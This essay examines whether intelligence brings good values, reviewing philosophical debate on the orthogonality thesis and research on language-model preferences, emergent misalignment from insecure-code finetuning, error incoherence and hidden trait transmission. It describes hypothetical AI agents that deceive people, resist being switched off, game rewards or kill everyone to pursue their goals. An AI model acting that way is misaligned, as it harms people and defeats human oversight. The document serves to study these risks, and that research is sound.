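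He has simpler methods for machines of roughly human ability. If engineers could copy human minds into computers, they could copy any motive a human has ever had, from a saint's to a serial killer's. They could go beyond human motives by exploiting the fact that people will work hard at almost anything under threat of death. In a single program, they could combine a capable planner whose main goal is to survive with a simple monitor that erases the planner unless the number of paperclips keeps rising. The program as a whole would be a capable agent that makes paperclips.

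The thesis is harder to defend for a superintelligence, which would probably result from a long process of improvement that might favour some goals over others. Armstrong defends it by imagining an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions. Anyone could ask it which action would best achieve some goal and then act on the answer, so the person and the oracle together would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. Armstrong infers that anyone who rejects the thesis must also believe that nobody can build an oracle.

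This is less absurd than Armstrong makes it sound. Someone who thinks that all superintelligent agents become moral would expect an oracle to care how people used its answers, and to refuse to help with a massacre, as a decent chemist would. Armstrong needs an oracle that answers however people use the information, so he assumes that great intelligence can exist without moral goals.

Armstrong argues more convincingly from the interests of designers. People who build an AI to serve their own goals lose out if its goals change, so they will try hard to prevent it. For every superintelligence to become moral, these efforts would always have to fail, even when the designers knew of the danger and chose their methods to avoid it. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Chess programs have since far surpassed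 the best humans and show no sign of doing so, though a critic can fairly object that they contain no information about hunger. Armstrong claims only that his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for agents that people could build, and on that basis he warns designers not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". They reconstruct the case from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In the first it means general intelligence, which is what people have, only more of it, and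 in the second it means merely instrumental intelligence, a skill at finding means to a given end. This change of meaning makes the argument invalid.

Using the instrumental meaning of "intelligence" throughout would remove the ambiguity, but Müller and Cannon doubt that the agent would then be dangerous enough. A chess program only works out moves on the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to recognize that it could improve its chances of winning by seizing more computers or getting rid of its opponents. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways of following orders, with a general, who may decide that a battle isn't worth winning. They ask why an AI that can reflect as broadly as the general would never question whether chess is worth winning.

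Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. In the usual story, it can realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off and that killing everybody would improve its chances, but apparently not that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program can have all of these thoughts, but that being able to consider a statement doesn't mean being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence stops it from believing so. It can also consider whether killing everybody would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer victories at Go", the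 answer is no. If "bad" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the program may well agree and carry on anyway, because it cares about winning, not suffering.

Häggström also thinks that reflection would usually leave an agent's goal unchanged. An agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and until it changes its mind, its only standard is its present goal. A paperclip-making agent that considers devoting itself to ecosystems instead will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which will usually be to keep its present goal. In Arbital's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he could foresee what he would do after taking it.

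In exceptional cases, an agent has reason to give up its goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to smash a paperclip-making AI, along with every paperclip it comes across, unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it does, the stronger AI promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker accepts, because changing its goal will now result in more paperclips than keeping it.

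So an intelligent agent with a settled goal has good reasons to keep it, and Häggström is right that an agent can question a goal without abandoning it. A man may ask himself whether he cares too much about his daughter and decide that he doesn't. But Häggström assumes that the agent has one definite final goal, which also governs how it reflects. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip maker couldn't rise above its narrow view, Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never really been its final goal. He admits that this is a bit circular.

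People often have several conflicting goals and no fixed rule for choosing between them, so thinking about them can change which one they pursue. Häggström suggests that this flexibility may come from confusion about what we want, not from greater intelligence. He may be right about people, but a trained AI could be just as confused. He also reports Armstrong's suggestion of a middle position, in which an agent's goals might drift as it reflected and then settle at one of a limited number of resting points. Developers would then have to start the AI close enough to a good resting point for its goals to settle there.

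### Do knowledge and values develop together?

Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that real intelligence cannot be separated from values. In living things the two evolved together, because both served survival. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is expressing a dislike and, in effect, predicting that the berry may be poisonous. When it looks around the forest, it picks out food and predators rather than taking a neutral inventory.

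Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs values to decide what to ignore. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That makes 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An AI that tried to work out how every possible action would affect the number of paperclips would never make one. AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

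Heylighen argues that language models avoid it by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and that they absorb the writers' values along the way. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "wrong". Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such models. He also thinks they have no drive to dominate anyone, because that drive comes from natural selection, which they haven't gone through.

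The frame problem shows that an agent needs some way of judging what is relevant, but what is relevant depends on the agent's goal. A burglar and a fire inspector can walk through the same house and both ignore nearly everything in it, though the burglar looks for silver and the inspector looks for exits. The chess example counts against Heylighen, because chess programs handle the many possible sequences of moves by learning which positions tend to win, and they need no human morality for that. Knowledge and values may well develop together without the values being kind, and Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness.

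Heylighen's case is better as an argument about which goals are likely, since the way developers make an AI surely affects what it wants. But human writing is an unlikely source of consistently good values. Heylighen thinks the training texts are highly unlikely to contain plans for murder or theft, but crime novels and trial reports are full of them, and a program that predicts text well must be able to continue a villain's speech too. He also wants developers to train models to refuse criminals' requests, which would hardly be necessary if knowledge always came with good values.

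In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Dung says a critic would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals in order to have, or to learn, certain abilities. Dung thinks current AI research is evidence against this. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward and learns to increase it. Developers can train programs to excel at earning almost any reward, provided it isn't too rare, including rewards that make no sense. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by going round in circles for ever instead of playing as the designers intended.

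Dung acknowledges that this evidence has limits. Nobody knows whether such a wide variety of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only some rewards could, that would restrict the agent's goals. A system's final goal is also harder to identify when developers train it in other ways, though researchers can measure which outcomes language models prefer. The claim that people could build a superintelligence with almost any goal is therefore less secure than the claim that such a superintelligence could exist.

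### Moral truth and motivation

Another route to a moral superintelligence goes through philosophy. Dung sets out a version of the argument that he takes from earlier work by Häggström:

1. Some moral truths hold whatever anybody thinks about them. This is moral realism.
2. A superintelligence could discover these truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. This is moral internalism.
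4. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to act morally.

If realism is true, slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly everybody approved of it. Internalism is about the link between judging and wanting. Suppose a woman says she ought to visit her sick mother but feels no inclination to go. An internalist doubts she means it, whereas an externalist thinks she may mean it and not care.

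In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of those who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument needs. Some say that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and others that competing desires can outweigh the motivation. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might be stronger than its moral motivation.

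Dung's main reply grants internalism in its strong form. He asks us to consider an amoralist, perhaps a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives good advice but is unmoved by any of it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, because she doesn't really mean the words or lacks the concepts behind them. Internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, and doesn't predict how learning a lot of ethics will affect someone. A superintelligence could similarly say that killing is wrong and still kill everybody to make paperclips. A strong internalist would conclude that it hadn't been sincere, which, as Dung says, is not comforting.

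A defender of the argument might answer that an agent incapable of sincere moral judgements lacks an important kind of understanding, and so isn't superintelligent. We can define the word that way, but Arbital points out that doing so doesn't change what the agent can do, and we would still need a name for an agent that can outwit us.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts the thesis for less technical reasons. The paperclip maker is supposed to master moral philosophy so that it can deceive us, yet never use it to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but thinks it is far from obvious. He argues that if intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, we could not regard education as a way of making people better. He also says that the academics who became Nazis were mostly second-rate, with a few exceptions such as the physicist Pascual Jordan.

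Armstrong, by contrast, finds every sort of morality among brilliant scientists, and the immoral ones he lists include Philipp Lenard, a Nazi who had won the Nobel Prize in physics. Neither man counted cases systematically, and even if intelligence and goodness are linked in humans, they might not be in machines. Education may improve people partly because they already care somewhat about others, and it shows them whom their actions affect. An agent that didn't care at all could learn the same facts without becoming any kinder.

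Other critics of the thesis borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about all his future pains except those that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, although he knows he will hate it when Tuesday comes. The critics argue that a fully rational man would see that the day of the week makes no difference. They add that a superintelligence that could discover truths in mathematics should also be able to discover truths about what is worth wanting.

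The man's preference looks irrational, but he isn't mistaken about any fact. He knows how much an operation will hurt and that the names of the days are conventions. He could be the best planner in the world and still schedule all his operations for Tuesdays. The example therefore suggests that someone can want absurd things without lacking intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense. To use the example against the thesis, the critics must assume that better prediction and planning bring better judgement about ends, which is the point in dispute.

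The philosopher Peter Railton has a more modest argument, which doesn't require every superintelligence to be moral. As Dung reports it, Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, systems that become superintelligent would normally become morally sensitive in the process. Dung replies that understanding morality doesn't entail caring about it. This is a good answer to people who infer good goals from skill at moral reasoning, but Railton can be read as claiming that the system also learns to care. Whether it does depends on how minds learn, which the conceptual distinction between understanding and caring can't settle.

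Dung also has to explain why people so often revise their final goals. He suggests that our real final goals are basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up. This is hard to believe, since a mother who dies to save her child acts against those drives. His more plausible suggestion is that the process that fixes an AI's final goals may be separate from its reasoning, while in humans the two may not be separate.

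Häggström calls the combination of premises that would make every superintelligence moral the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but because nobody can rule it out, he thinks it should somewhat lower our estimate of the risk of catastrophe. For example, if the risk would be 10% without this convergence on morality, a 20% chance of convergence would lower it to 8%, assuming convergence would always prevent catastrophe.

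### A moral agent might still oppose us

Even that calculation may be too optimistic, because a perfectly moral agent would not necessarily do what is good for humans. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A superintelligence that acted on it would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very unlikely to be what produces the most, so the agent would replace us.

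Bostrom proposes a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the agent converts the other galaxies. But this would be possible only if the agent's designers could still influence its goals. An agent bound to follow the true morality would have no reason to leave us a galaxy it could put to better use.

Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, though they don't endorse that conclusion. Dung remarks that if extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. That may be true, but most people would resist anyway, and their goals would then conflict with those of a superintelligence that was in the right.

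Less extreme moral views would produce conflicts too. If the suffering of farm animals matters as much as some philosophers think, a moral superintelligence might want to close most livestock farms immediately. It might also want to move a large part of rich countries' income to people who need it more. Many of us would object, and some would still object after hearing that the agent had the better argument.

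Even moral agents might have conflicting goals. Ordinary morality allows parents to favour their own children, and arguably requires it, so two perfectly moral fathers might each want the last place in a lifeboat for his own daughter. If the true morality is like this, some goals would conflict even if everyone agreed about ethics. A strictly impartial morality would remove conflicts between agents who all followed it, but not their conflicts with people who didn't.

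### Do people expect clever machines to be kind?

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett tested whether ordinary people infer morality from intelligence. They ran nine studies, registering the methods and predictions for each in advance, and recruited British participants online for the five main ones. They report a total of 3,895 participants, but the samples they list add up to 3,913.

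In one study, 695 participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as extremely high, and others that it was very low. Those who read that it was extremely high rated the agent as more moral, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI. In another study, with 739 participants, about half read that a breakthrough had raised the agent's intelligence from very low to superhuman. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings of its morality rose by about 0.2 points for Tom and 1.1 for OmegaAI.

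These participants might have meant only that a cleverer agent would know more about right and wrong. Myers and Everett therefore asked another 362 people to rate moral competence, such as understanding moral norms, separately from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They told this group to treat intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has, which is close to Bostrom's definition. The table shows the estimated change in each rating after the agent became superintelligent.

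| Rating (1–7) | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (could be chance) | +2.0 |
| Dangerousness | +0.5 | −0.4 |

So people expected greater intelligence to improve the AI's motives as well as its knowledge, and expected this more strongly of the AI than of the man. In the last study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how greater intelligence would affect the agent. These participants also expected better motives, but about equally for Tom and OmegaAI.

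The results on danger were mixed. In the last study, participants expected a more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. They may have thought that it would probably mean well but could do more harm if it didn't.

The main experiments compared superhuman or very high intelligence with very low intelligence. People may reasonably expect a stupid AI to treat them unfairly through incompetence, so the results don't show what they expect when a clever AI becomes much cleverer. Two of the four pilot studies started with an AI comparable to current models, and participants still rated it as more moral after its intelligence rose, but those studies did not separate its motives from its competence.

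Myers and Everett say that we can't tell from people's beliefs about clever machines whether those beliefs are right. They note that today's more capable models tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but they attribute this largely to developers' efforts at safety training. Someone who trusts a model because it is clever may therefore be right for the wrong reason, and would still trust it after someone else removed that training.

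## What language models show about ability and values

Researchers can study ability and values together in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving hundreds of questions to many models that differ in ability.

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model grammar, facts and how people argue. But predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and *Desired behaviors* describes this difference as a source of the alignment problem. In post-training, the developer therefore trains the model on examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own answers, until it usually behaves as the developer wants.

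A developer could in principle teach a very capable pretrained model to be cruel. But the companies that can afford the largest pretraining runs can also afford the most careful post-training, and they all want to sell a polite assistant. This would tend to make the most capable models better behaved even if ability itself did nothing to improve behavior. A model that predicts text better also learns the values common in that text more exactly. We should therefore expect ability and values to be correlated among the models on sale, even if they are separable.

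### Do preferences become more coherent and more alike?

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They also swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference.

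They then tried to explain each model's choices by a single scale of value. Every outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by exactly the amount under the fraction line, it is about 84%. When such a scale predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent.

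The scale fitted larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot. The largest models produced cycles in fewer than 1% of sets of three options, compared with a quarter for choices made by coin toss. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

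Preferences also became more alike as models became more capable, which the paper calls "utility convergence". Some of this similarity may come from better measurement. Suppose two models share the same underlying ranking but answer inconsistently, so that each measured ranking has a correlation of only 0.5 with the shared one. If the errors are independent, the two measured rankings will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, with each other. If both models answer more consistently and the 0.5 rises to 0.9, the correlation between the measured rankings rises to 0.81, although the models' values haven't changed.

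The main objection to the method is that a forced choice can create the appearance of a preference. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But a model with no preference about nationality still has to answer "A" or "B", and a faint association with a country's name may determine which it picks. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment that added a neutral option, which GPT-4o chose in every comparison. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of what the model values, although the bias could still do harm in a system that allocates ambulances, which can't always choose the neutral option.

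The wording of a prompt can matter just as much. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four models on the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Changing the prompt shifted the answers by 69 to 100 percentage points.

Work on newer models has confirmed that their choices are coherent but raised doubts about what that coherence means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. When the study used these utilities in behavioural experiments, however, it found a gap between them and the models' behaviour. Graham and colleagues also describe a test in which models that had picked A over B often failed to pick an improved version of A over B, whatever their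 ability.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose, so that the results didn't rely on what models say they would like. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and nearly all preferred questions that resembled what models write about when free to choose.

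The models agreed more on some kinds of choice than others. When they chose between types of question, the rankings of two models typically had a correlation of about 0.79. For tasks from different industries, the typical correlation was about 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models had correlations close to zero or slightly negative. On the industry tasks, both strong and weak models agreed more with models of similar ability. This looks more like shared preferences shifting as models improve than scattered preferences converging.

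### Narrow training with broad effects

Good values can be easy to dislodge from a capable model, which suggests that they don't come with intelligence. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Their *Nature* article extends a 2025 paper that introduced the effect as "emergent misalignment". They finetuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it.

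As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after training. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

The insecure code alone did not cause this. Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the examples seem to reveal. Someone who hides flaws in a customer's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but writing the same flaws for a lesson is no sign of bad character.

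The effect also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained, so it doesn't require post-training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn to limit their bad behaviour to the narrow task, but that general bad behaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the effect. It also varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before finetuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

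The effect was stronger in more capable models. It was nearly absent in weaker models and appeared in about 50% of answers from GPT-4.1, a more capable successor to GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues think that weak models may be unable to infer a malicious intention from flawed code. If so, the understanding that helps a model recognise bad character also makes it easier to train the model to take on such a character.

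Ability also fell, so this is not a clean demonstration that values can change while ability stays the same. Graham and colleagues made similar models from GPT-4.1 and tested them on school mathematics problems. The one trained on insecure code scored 16 points lower than before, and one trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored dropped 20 points. Most of their other finetuned models lost nothing, so damage to ability is a common side effect but not an inevitable one.

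Graham and colleagues also raise the more serious objection that the usual measure doesn't distinguish a consistently malicious model from one whose misaligned answers don't fit together. Researchers count the misaligned answers and discard those that make no sense, but they don't check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

To check this, Graham and colleagues put 175 short, clear questions to each model 20 times. Another AI sorted the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If a fraction p<sub>k</sub> of the answers takes position k, the spread is

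H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> ln p<sub>k</sub>

and e<sup>H</sup> is the effective number of positions. If all 20 answers agree, this number is 1, and if they split evenly between two positions, it is 2. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06. Finetuning raised H by between 0.10 and 0.85, and a rise of 0.85 means about 2.3 times as many positions.

The insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. Another model, trained on innocuous facts that together matched Hitler's biography, often answered as Hitler when asked "Who are you?" and was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" Models this inconsistent about identity hardly have a settled evil goal. The training method may partly explain the incoherence, because mixing ordinary examples into the data restored coherence in two models that Graham and colleagues had given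 a political slant. They ran only a few such trials, though, and all their finetuned models came from GPT-4.1, so we don't know whether the strongest models of 2026 would become as incoherent.

### Steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or a hot mess?

The classic fear about superintelligence is of an agent that pursues the wrong goal competently and consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of capable models look like that, or whether the models fail in a different way each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

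error = bias² + variance

A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias. If a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times and always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias, but if its answers are scattered, much of the error is variance.

Hägele and colleagues applied this to science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

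The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions their errors were somewhat more scattered, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these models reduced bias faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

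Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objects that their measure, error-incoherence, can't support this because it is only the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.01 and 0.03. The larger model has a tenth of the total error and a lower variance, but its error-incoherence is 75%, compared with 25% for the small model.

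RobertM also points out that an error caused by lack of ability isn't a sign of a wrong goal. A student who always confuses mass with weight has a consistent bias in physics, but he isn't pursuing a bad goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on longer reasoning. A long chain of plausible steps may justify more of the available answers than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions and would be little evidence about the models.

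In replies to RobertM's post, the researchers agreed that the term "coherence" had misled readers and that parts of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence, and they revised their blog post. But they defended the main finding, arguing that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. They also argued that an agent with a secret plan would show up as bias because it would keep steering towards the same unwanted outcome.

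That last reply works only if the test gives the agent a reason to reveal its plan. An agent may make random mistakes on a task that has nothing to do with its plan. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had well-specified goals, and that bias might come to dominate where developers train a model towards the wrong objective. Their results are therefore about how models fall short of well-specified goals, while much of the worry about superintelligence is about badly specified ones.

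Graham and colleagues re-examined the raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend, with larger models more consistent. Their own result, that leading models hold close to one position per question, fits that trend. But they used short questions, and they say their test is designed to catch only glaring contradictions, so it can't show whether a model stays consistent through a day's work.

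An agent also doesn't need to be free of contradictions to be powerful. A commenter on RobertM's post thought Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, yet it is obviously more capable.

### Why capable models resemble one another

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that capable models have similar preferences because they learned from much the same text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) notes that models that fitted the same text perfectly would all make identical predictions, which makes this explanation more plausible. Real models fit the text imperfectly. When they differ only in their random starting point, they grow to agree on common words such as "the", but on other words they may agree less at the end of training than at the beginning.

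Models can also inherit values from one another, since developers often train them on text that other models wrote. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated only lists of numbers, and a model trained on those lists could become misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. Both models started from the same base model, so the experiment doesn't show that such hidden signals can pass between different companies' models, but openly expressed opinions surely can.

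Another explanation is that nearly all developers train their models to be helpful, avoid harm and stay out of trouble. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined which questions lead models to give way to a user's mistaken opinion. Across 29 model families, the finished model's pattern of giving way on particular questions was almost entirely absent before post-training. Two versions of the open model OLMo 3 shared their pretraining and part of their post-training, but developed different patterns once their training diverged.

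Pretraining can still influence values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score answers during post-training. They gave Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma the same further training on the same data. The Llama versions still favoured words about achievement and independence, while the Gemma versions favoured words about warmth and cooperation. The researchers traced the difference to the pretrained models.

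The remaining explanation is that intelligence itself makes values converge, as moral realists might hope. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that the values of highly capable models cluster together, while those of smaller models vary more. But the smaller models also tend to have had less mature post-training, so comparing commercially available models can't show whether intelligence caused the difference.

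Researchers would have to vary ability, training text and post-training policy independently to separate the explanations. They could assemble two bodies of text that teach the same science and languages but express different values, and write two post-training policies that reward different conduct. They would then train models of several sizes on every combination of text and policy, give them all the same preference test, and correct for inconsistent answers. The table shows what each explanation predicts for pairs of models as their ability increases.

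| If the main cause is | Same text, different policies | Different text, same policy | Different text, different policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared text | Values converge | Values stay apart | Values stay apart |
| Similar policies | Values stay apart | Values converge | Values stay apart |
| Intelligence itself | Values converge | Values converge | Values converge |

The last column matters most, because only intelligence predicts convergence there. The experiments on OLMo and on reward models each cover a small part of the table, and in both, differences in training left differences in behaviour. But neither tested whether those differences shrink as models become more capable.

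The full comparison would be expensive, and the texts would be hard to assemble. Almost every human society disapproves of murder within the group, so two large collections of human writing would still reflect many of the same values. Convergence in the last column would therefore be suggestive but not decisive. A stricter test would need capable agents that had learned without human writing, perhaps in simulated worlds.

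### Possible goals and likely goals

One version of the orthogonality thesis holds that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal are possible. Similarities among existing models can't refute this, because agents with other goals could be possible even if nobody has built them. The models can't confirm it either, because they aren't superintelligent and an agent's choice between two items doesn't reveal what it wants for its own sake. They also provide little evidence about whether an agent would keep its goals as it grew more intelligent, since a larger model is usually a new model rather than an improved version of a smaller one.

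The evidence bears somewhat more on whether people could build a capable agent with almost any goal. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and the change carried over to new situations. Emergent misalignment shows that developers can also change a model's values by accident, and that changing one value may change many others. So the values of current models are easy to change but hard to set precisely. Nobody has shown that a developer could give a capable model an arbitrary goal that it would pursue consistently.

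Language models are most informative about the goals of the systems people actually build. Leading models usually give decent and consistent answers to clear questions, which counts against the view that current methods produce bad values by default. But training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad code undid much of this good behaviour, and the more capable GPT-4.1 was more susceptible. If training text and company policy explain the good behaviour, it could disappear when a developer changes either, however intelligent the model is.

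## Why good reasoners with different goals can still fight

If a very intelligent agent has goals that clash with ours, we might still hope to reason with it. Good reasoners should at least agree on the facts. Suppose two doctors disagree about how likely it is that a patient has pneumonia, because one has seen the X-ray and the other the blood test. When they compare estimates, each learns from the other's, and the two estimates should move closer together.

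The mathematician Robert Aumann proved an exact version of this in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Suppose two people have the same prior, which means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same evidence. They then see different evidence about some event and revise their probabilities. The revised probabilities must be equal if they are common knowledge, which means that both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

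The theorem doesn't cover what either person wants. Two sisters may agree on exactly how much their late mother's house is worth, and agree that each would be happy there, but both still want it. Neither has made a mistake, so further discussion can't settle the matter by correcting one.

People and a machine may struggle to agree even about the facts. Evolution and upbringing shaped people's starting assumptions, while training shaped the machine's, so those assumptions may differ. To agree, each side must also know what the other believes, and agents with different goals often have reasons to lie about that.

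### The range of peaceful bargains

Conflicting goals need not lead to a fight, because fighting uses up things that both sides value. If the sisters go to court, legal fees will take part of the house's value. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight when they could agree in advance on the likely result and avoid the losses of war.

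In his model, A and B must divide something worth 1. A gets a share x, and B gets the rest. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and fighting costs them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. The expected value of a fight is therefore p − c<sub>A</sub> for A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> for B. A prefers a peaceful split if x is more than p − c<sub>A</sub>. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>, which is the same as x being less than p + c<sub>B</sub>. Both therefore prefer peace whenever

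p − c<sub>A</sub> < x < p + c<sub>B</sub>

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, so it exists as long as fighting costs something. If p is 0.6 and each side's costs are 0.1, both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. Costs are measured relative to the value of the prize, so a side that cares little about winning has high costs even if the fight would do it little damage.

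Now suppose A is far stronger, with p = 0.99, c<sub>A</sub> = 0.01 and c<sub>B</sub> = 0.1. The formula gives a range from 0.98 to 1.09, but the range stops at 1 because A can't have more than everything. Peace is still possible, and B would accept almost any terms because fighting is worth −0.09 to it. But B can get at most 0.02, half from its 1% chance of winning and half from A's wish to avoid the losses of a fight. If A were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, the model would give it no reason to leave B anything.

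Optimists are therefore right that a great difference in power doesn't make war inevitable. The difference changes the terms of peace, but the two agents' goals still conflict, since B would like more than 0.02 and A would like B to have less.

Both sides will prefer some bargain to fighting if the prize can be divided and neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake. Neither side can be so fond of gambling, either, that it prefers an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Fearon thinks these assumptions are usually reasonable for states, and then asks what could stop the two sides from finding such a bargain.

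### Secrets and bluffs

One obstacle is that each side may know things the other doesn't. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is p, and B thinks its own is r. A will insist on at least p − c<sub>A</sub>, and B on at least r − c<sub>B</sub>. A prize worth 1 can meet both demands only if p + r − 1 is no more than c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, so the bargaining range disappears if both sides are too optimistic.

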